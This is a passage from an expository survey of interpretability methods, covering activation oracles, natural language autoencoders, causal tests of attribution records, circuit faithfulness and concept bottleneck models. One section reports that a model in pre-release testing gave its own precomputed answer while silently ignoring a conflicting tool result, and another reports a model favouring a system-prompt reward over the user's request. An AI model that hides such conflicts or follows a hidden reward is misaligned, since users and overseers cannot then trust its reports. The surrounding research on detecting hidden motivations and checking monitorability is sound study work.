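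Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which recovering the nearby text would not help the oracle. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with necessary information missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared word for word in the model's working on both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information. It did better when the researchers weakly pushed a model towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected this before the change was visible in the text.

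An oracle's ability to detect a quirk also depends on the model it was built from. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained one oracle on a model with a preference for Italian food and another on a model with a fixation on submarines. Each oracle could detect the other model's quirk but rarely detected its own model's. The researchers suggest that an oracle learns to ignore its model's quirk because the quirk is present in all the activations it trains on, but none of the correct answers refer to it. This is a problem for evidence records, because the obvious way to study a model is to build the oracle from that model.

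### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles are trained on questions that researchers can already answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that doesn't need such questions. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain enough information to identify the activation.

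A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

1. Run the target model on some text and save one activation *h*, usually from about two thirds of the way through the layers. Scale it to length 1.
2. Give *h* to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of the activation, and *h* takes the place of one token. The verbalizer writes a description *z*, usually four or five short snippets.
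3. Give *z* to the reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer *h* came from. A learned conversion turns its activation at the last token into a guess, *R*(*z*).
4. Measure the squared distance between *h* and *R*(*z*).

Training minimises the average of this distance, the loss *L*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / *V*,

where *V* is the loss one would get by always guessing the average activation. If *V* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

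A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

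The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to better reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to turn the new descriptions into activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style, because nothing else in the objective requires readable English. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

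Translating activations into sentences takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### The tool that returned 492

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A user who couldn't see the tool's output would reasonably assume the number came from the tool.

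The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the features for numbers ending in 91 had the stronger effect.

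Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it does not test their conclusion about the model's intentions. An evidence record should list the precomputed answer as confirmed and the references to deception as unconfirmed.

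### Editing a description to change the output

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference Δ to the model's real activation:

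*h* → *h* + α |*h*| × Δ / |Δ|,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding "mouse" to an activation might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without adding any number or the word "odd". Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. But its original preference for even numbers was fragile, and the experiment did not replicate on the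 publicly available version of Opus.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest that the added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new sentence in its prompt. On this view, the experiment shows that the altered state affects the choice of number but does not establish whether that state was a belief.

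These tests also check only the part of a description that the researchers edit. Everything else appears in both versions, so its effect largely cancels out when they take the difference. For example, the descriptions of the couplet quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt, and the success of the mouse edit doesn't support that part of the descriptions.

### Which parts of a description to trust

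Invented details like the white jacket are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had another model check its claims about that text. About 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of those that named a person or other entity and 24% of those that gave a specific detail. False claims were usually related to the text's actual content. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text didn't mention.

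The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims that appeared at several tokens were more often true. They also checked claims with the reconstructor by deleting one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

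Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text before the activation contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. This measure can count correct claims about the model's plans as unsupported, because the earlier text can't confirm that the model is about to write "rabbit". But it is fair to count invented names as errors, such as the three false names that one NLA gave for a singer whose real name was in the text.

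An unreliable description can still give investigators a useful lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. In a separate test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator found a model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one.

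### Starting from false descriptions

The first stage of training relies on Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. An experiment that Lek and colleagues cite tested what happens when those guesses are false. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. For one they used ordinary summaries, and for the other they told Claude to write statements related to the text but entirely false. A language model then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were true of the text.

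| Initial descriptions | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which descriptions were more reliable. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less truthful.

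It did remove irrelevant material. When the experimenters ended every initial description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of this stage. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

In the false descriptions, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to invent everything else, and the reconstruction depends heavily on that word. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. A little accurate information may therefore account for most of the score.

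The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup, so the figures may not apply to larger models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produces many more true claims despite a lower FVE of about 0.61. Findings also differ on the effect of further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

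### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false sentence

The reconstructor only needs to work out which activation the verbalizer saw, and a false sentence can be enough for that. Suppose a verbalizer writes accurate descriptions. Now swap "Uganda" and "Kenya" in all of them, and have the reconstructor swap the names back before it reads them. Every description of an activation about either country is now wrong, but every reconstruction is the same as before. If *D* is the verbalizer and σ is the swap,

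*R*(σ(σ(*D*(*h*)))) = *R*(*D*(*h*)),

because swapping twice changes nothing. The loss is identical, so it gives training no reason to prefer the true version. Šekrst and Geld summarise the problem by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it.

The initial summaries make such a complete swap unlikely, because both models start out using words in their normal sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't encode hidden information in its choice of words. The test can't rule out false content, because translating a sentence about Kenya into French doesn't change its subject.

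False codes have developed in small artificial settings. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained NLAs on short template stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor learned to depend on some false wording. This dependence largely disappeared when Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, which indicates that the code was specific to the original pair.

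Dingeto also tested 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, most of the score seems to come from the general subject of the text.

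In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation gave a better reconstruction than a description of another activation in all 320 comparisons. But it gave a better reconstruction than a fluent version of itself with one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The reconstruction score can therefore show that a description belongs to a particular activation, but it is close to useless for checking a single fact in the description.

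Lek and colleagues point out that the usual loss also fails to reward some true information. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to output a single direction. If it outputs north, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The average error is also 2 without the description, so the loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing it.

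They therefore built Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor represents a range of possible activations and can use such partial information. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for a third model, Apertus. Most claims still lack support, and the new objective does not directly reward truth either.

### What a model can put into words

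An activation may also contain information that the model itself can't report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which contents a model can put into words, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in an activation affect the final layer and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The resulting table of numbers, *J*, gives every token *y* a score:

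score(*y*) = *Jh* · *W*(*y*).

Apart from a scaling step, this is the ordinary formula for a logit, with *J* replacing all the remaining layers. Averaging over many prompts identifies words that the activation generally makes the model ready to use, even if the model won't use them in this answer.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer to match in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

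Only a small part of what a model represents about a concept seems to be available for such reports. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation for a concept and separated the part that could be built from a few of the lens's word directions from the remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another item by swapping one of the two parts. Swapping the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

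Models use some of this other information without being ready to report it. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65, so the question itself had made the line length reportable. This is another reason to be cautious about explanations a model gives afterwards, because asking for an explanation can change what the model's activations contain.

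The lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens. If a model splits "Kampala" into two tokens, the basic version of the lens has no direction for the city. An NLA can describe the city in as many words as necessary, but it may name the wrong one, such as Nairobi.

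## Testing a record against the computation

If a description of an activation names Nairobi and the model then writes "Kampala", the mistake is obvious. Most mistakes in evidence records are harder to spot, because nobody knows in advance which passages, neurons or reasons an answer depends on. Investigators can test a record by using it to predict the effects of changes to the prompt or the model, then making those changes and comparing the results with the predictions.

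### The procedure

Suppose a record attributes "Kampala" mainly to an encyclopedia entry in the prompt. The test has six steps:

1. Turn the record into predictions. If the entry has a score of 3, deleting it should lower the logit of "Kampala", relative to "Nairobi", by 3. If a hotel advertisement has a score of 0, deleting it should change nothing.
2. Choose the interventions, including some that nobody used to make the record. A record fitted to the effects of deletions will probably predict further deletions well, so editing the entry is a harder test.
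3. Fix the measure, the tolerance and the number of prompts before running anything. Someone who chooses them afterwards can get almost any record to pass.
4. Add controls. A random control makes the same change to randomly chosen parts of the same size. A sham control makes a similar change but keeps the relevant content, for example by replacing the entry with a paraphrase. If the paraphrase changes the answer as much as the deletion did, the missing fact was not the cause.
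5. Repeat the test on prompts that played no part in making the record.
6. Report how much of the output the record accounts for, and list the predictions that failed.

Yavuz found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) that a random control is not enough by itself. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was the capital of a country, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the preference by 24%.

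Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they take on questions about other countries, and the preference stayed the same. The neurons hold nearly the same value whatever the country is. The model needs that value to answer, but the value apparently carries no information about which city is right. A record that listed these neurons as the source of "Paris" would have passed the random control and the test on new questions. It would have failed this second intervention, because the new values would have weakened the preference for "Paris" if the record were correct.

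### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two common measures compare the probability *p* of the original answer under different deletions:

sufficiency = *p*(everything) − *p*(only the listed parts),

comprehensiveness = *p*(everything) − *p*(everything except the listed parts).

Suppose the model gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.95. The probability is 0.93 when the encyclopedia entry is the only passage, and 0.40 when the entry is the only passage removed. The sufficiency score is the first drop, 0.02, and the comprehensiveness score is the second, 0.55. A good record has a low sufficiency score, despite its name, and a high comprehensiveness score. A record that lists the entire prompt does as well as possible on both, so the scores mean little unless the record is short.

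Both measures require running the model on incomplete inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inflated both scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. This is possible because a model's behaviour on incomplete inputs can change while its behaviour on ordinary ones stays the same.

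### Two passages that each suffice

Now suppose the prompt also contains an almanac page that names Kampala as the capital. The table uses invented figures to show three ways the two passages might combine. Each score is the logit of "Kampala" minus the logit of "Nairobi", so a negative score means the model answers "Nairobi".

| How the passages combine | Score with neither, one, both | Fall after deleting one | Rise after adding one to neither | Fall after deleting both | Shapley value of each |
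|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | −2, 4, 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Each adds half | −2, 1, 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Both are necessary | −2, −2, 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

When either passage is enough, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, although deleting both changes the answer to "Nairobi".

Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging over both orders in which the passages can be added. Whichever passage comes first raises the score by 6 and the second adds nothing, so the entry and the almanac each get 3. But each passage also gets 3 in the other two rows, so an engineer who reads "3" cannot tell what will happen after correcting one passage.

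No other pair of scores would predict all the deletions in the top row. Both scores must be 0 to predict the single deletions, but they must add up to 6 to predict the joint deletion. The record must therefore report the joint effect separately or state that either passage is enough. The three rows can be distinguished by combining two tests, deleting one passage when both are present (which corresponds to noising) and adding one when neither is present (which corresponds to denoising).

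Philosophers call the top row overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes the standard use of the term for causes that are not necessary for their effects. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers systematically miss such causes because they use methods designed to find things whose absence would have changed the output.

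Deletion tests give the same numbers under preemption as under overdetermination. Under preemption, the model used only the encyclopedia entry and would have used the almanac only if the entry had been missing. The record should then list the entry and mention the almanac as a backup, while under overdetermination it should list both passages. To distinguish the two cases, the investigator has to look at what the model did with the almanac in the original run.

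### Self-repair

Models also have backup mechanisms. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a model at random during training and could otherwise have trained them to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

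Possibly 30% of this repair involves no backup component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × Δdirect,

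where Δdirect is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Measuring the difference between two tokens helps, because the rescaling raises both logits.

Compensation can also leave the first event in a chain of causes with no effect on whether the last one happens. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Someone who has confirmed every edge in an attribution graph should therefore also test whether the first node affects the answer.

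The opposite policy, keeping only components that affect the answer, leaves out how the model builds its intermediate steps. A previous diagram included a Pythia-70M feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but showed no inputs to it. Mueller traced what activates this feature, instead of what affects the answer, and found earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

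### Circuits that omit backup paths

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is thought to carry out one task. The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers usually look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output. If either of two paths is enough on its own, this search is likely to keep one and discard the other.

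Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running the search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Comparing the results separates the three cases in the table's rows. Connections that only denoising finds belong to groups in which any one connection is enough. Those that only noising finds belong to groups in which all are necessary, and those that both find contribute separately.

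In a test on the task with John and Mary, removing one connection from an "any one is enough" group had little effect on the output, while removing two had a larger effect. This result partly follows from how the groups were formed, but it confirms that the model contains backup paths that a normal search would miss.

Testing every combination of connections is impractical. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the level Mahale studied, which form about 528 million pairs, and some backups may involve three or more paths.

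### The choice of ablation

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. For the circuit that picks "Mary", the published figure was 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recalculated this figure with other reasonable methods and got results above 100% and below 0%. The methods differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, used average activations or ones from another prompt, and treated all token positions alike. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of such choices.

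The result also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 100%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with percentages in the tens of thousands, presumably because the full model scored the two names almost equally there. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

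Some of the variation comes from putting the model in states that never occurred in training. Zeros and random noise are the worst replacement values in this respect. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing one head's output with zeros could raise the logit of the correct token, even when the head had been promoting that token, because the ablation changed the scale so much.

Activations from another prompt are more natural, but they remove only the information that differs between the prompts. This is why Yavuz's neurons seemed important under zero ablation and irrelevant when they were given values from other questions, and both results are correct. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the task's definition, so a record that reports a circuit's score without saying which ablation was used is incomplete.

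### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers know how a few models compute their outputs because they built the computation in. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Miller and colleagues used a compiled model that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the program, while copying the activation from another input preserves both. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and concluded that three search methods were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search methods, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

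Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked three strict tests on two compiled models before applying them to four circuits that people had discovered. The tests require that a circuit perform as well as the whole model, that the performance of what remains after removing the circuit not track the whole model's performance, and that the circuit contain no unnecessary connections. The compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the four discovered circuits, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and the two in GPT-2 small passed none. In one of those two, about half the connections could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

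The discovered circuits did much better against a weaker standard. Both circuits in GPT-2 small reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. The first two strict tests are also easier to pass with few examples, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference or no dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

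Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, which have redundant paths and neurons that serve several functions. A method that fails on a compiled model is probably unsound, but success there is weak evidence that it will work on a chatbot. Researchers have tested training data attribution and stated reasons by planting a fact or a hint in an ordinary model. This is more realistic, but it reveals only the source of the answer, not the steps in between.

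### Information that is present but unused

A probe can read information from an activation that the model never uses. For example, changing Shih and colleagues' directions for confident wording at one layer barely affected the answer. Sparse autoencoder features can have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the feature's direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that the decoder can store exactly the right direction for a concept while the encoder almost never activates the feature. A comparison of directions would count this as a success, but ablating the feature would do nothing.

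Interventions can also produce the opposite error, suggesting that a model uses a direction when it doesn't. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for Uganda and −1 for Kenya, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0 without intervention, but later components would write "Kampala" if it were 1. Someone tests the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally, by replacing the Kenya run's value along it with the Uganda run's value. This adds 1 to both numbers, turning (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the model writes "Kampala".

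The intervention worked even though neither number carried information about the country to the output in the original runs. It activated a dormant pathway by creating a state that neither prompt produces. Some researchers regard such results as illusions, while others reply that a direction that predicts and controls the output is still useful. An engineer who wants to change an answer can accept that reply, but an evidence record should describe what happened in the original run.

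### Several explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can pass the standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first, among other ways.

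The network was small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

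A sufficiency test shows only that a circuit can perform the task, and a network with redundant paths contains many circuits that can. The 85 circuits therefore conflict only if each record is meant to show how the network performs the task. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they passed a test based on interventions and describe different intermediate steps.

One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept many explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Another is to look for a single explanation by requiring it to account for every part of the network, including parts outside the proposed mechanism. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments. Critics might object that toy networks differ from language models, but Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show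 why the problem disappears in larger networks.

Yavuz's second experiment suggests that it doesn't disappear, at least in models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The questions took two steps to answer. One led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, "Scar". Copying 12 neurons' activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" usually made the models prefer "Simba", and the same was true of similar questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. In the *Lion King* example, four neurons were enough for Qwen3-1.7B.

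A control weakens the claim that these neurons carry "Simba". Activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", though the matching activations also made "Simba" more likely.

### Random baselines

If a method's results still look good after someone replaces part of what it learns with random numbers, those results are poor evidence that it learned anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four designs each reproduced 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the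 rare ones.

On activations from real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions did almost as well on three standard measures:

| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| How well a written label predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well the best single feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
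| How cleanly swapping features edits one fact about a subject | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "close to random" directions could learn more than that phrase suggests. Each could drift until its cosine similarity with its starting point was 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Directions that could not move did worse, explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85% and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. Even the versions with fixed directions learned when to activate each feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They did not test transcoders, which attribution graphs use.

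*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model itself. Autoencoders trained on models with random weights often got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A clear label can therefore describe a pattern in the text that would appear in almost any network.

One test is whether a feature reappears when someone retrains the autoencoder with a different seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from random models get high scores but don't reappear. With trained models, the result depends on the number of features in the autoencoder. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92% of features in a 512-feature autoencoder, but only 55% in one with 32,768 features.

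A stronger check is whether matching features have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this on vision models. Depending on the setting, 54, 230 or 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, and none of 4,608 deliberately mismatched pairs did. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found that learned features beat a random dictionary of the same size at matching biomedical terms. That dictionary had no learned parts, so it was easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' restricted versions. Together these results suggest that many features are real, but that a record should not treat a feature as real just because its label fits.

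### When the measures disagree

Two careful investigators may choose different measures, and Mahale tested how much this matters. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on GPT-2 small and the task with John and Mary. Each resulting circuit was automatically turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the model responsible and the size of the circuit. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of settings. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

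The choice of measure had the largest influence. At the study's threshold, comprehensiveness almost always yielded a circuit, while sufficiency yielded none in 78% of cases. With a single measure throughout, 59% of pairs still disagreed. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42% for random circuits.

The 73% figure probably overstates the problem for careful work. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size chose the right name about half the time, which is no better than guessing. They would have failed any reasonable sufficiency test, so they should not have been filed as evidence. The study also covers only one task in one small model, but it still gives a good reason to repeat an analysis with other defensible settings and report how often the conclusion changes.

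Shi and colleagues found that, for both circuits in GPT-2 small, patching the circuit alone did more damage than patching the entire model. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Patching the entire model gives its normal output for the other prompt, but patching only the circuit mixes two runs, and the mixture may be worse than either. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore not always evidence that the circuit is complete.

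### What no list of scores can guarantee

Some failures would remain even with perfect measurements. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves this for a large family of methods. In these methods, the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The family includes Shapley values and integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the actual input.

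Suppose the encyclopedia entry is the only input, and the logit of "Kampala" is 10 without it and 15 with one copy of it. The entry's score must then be 5. A second copy might raise the logit to 20, leave it at 15 or lower it to 12. The score is 5 in every case, so it can't be used to predict the second copy's effect.

The theorems extend this to many inputs and to questions such as whether a small change would raise or lower the output. In the worst case, someone who sees only the scores can do no better than guess. The result assumes the model could be almost any function of its inputs, which is roughly true of large neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, where each input has the same effect everywhere. It also doesn't show that the scores are usually useless, because real models may behave more regularly than the worst case.

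It also doesn't apply to someone who can run the model again, because they can add the second copy of the entry and see the answer.

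## Building models that produce their own records

The methods in the previous sections are attempts to work out what a finished model's answers depend on. MYCIN's developers didn't have this problem, because the program printed the rules it had used. Some researchers are trying to give neural networks a similar property by training them so that their answers pass through parts that people can read.

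### Concept bottlenecks

In 2020 Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that predicts a label from scores for named concepts. To identify a bird, it might score concepts such as "black wings" and "hooked beak", then choose the species from those scores alone. If a score is wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

No list of concepts covers everything a language model might write about. In 2024, Guide Labs co-founder Aya Ismail and other researchers adapted the design to models that generate content. They added unknown concepts, which the model learns by itself, without labels.

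Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model built this way, with 8 billion weights. The model has 33,732 known concepts, whose labels the company fixed before training, and 101,196 unknown concepts. Guide Labs interprets an unknown concept by looking at the words the concept promotes most, as its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains.

Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in one at a time, each time choosing the one it is most confident about. The concept design doesn't depend on diffusion. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) also applies it to models that predict the next token.

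### Where the labels came from

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they made one. They had a language model, Mistral Small, describe 44 million short stretches of text with about 500 million tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent. Mistral Small named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the concepts and used it to label the whole training set, about 11 billion stretches of text.

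To check that the names meant something to people, the researchers showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators saw a recognisable concept in 55% of cases. In a second round covering 34 concepts, raters gave Mistral's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50.

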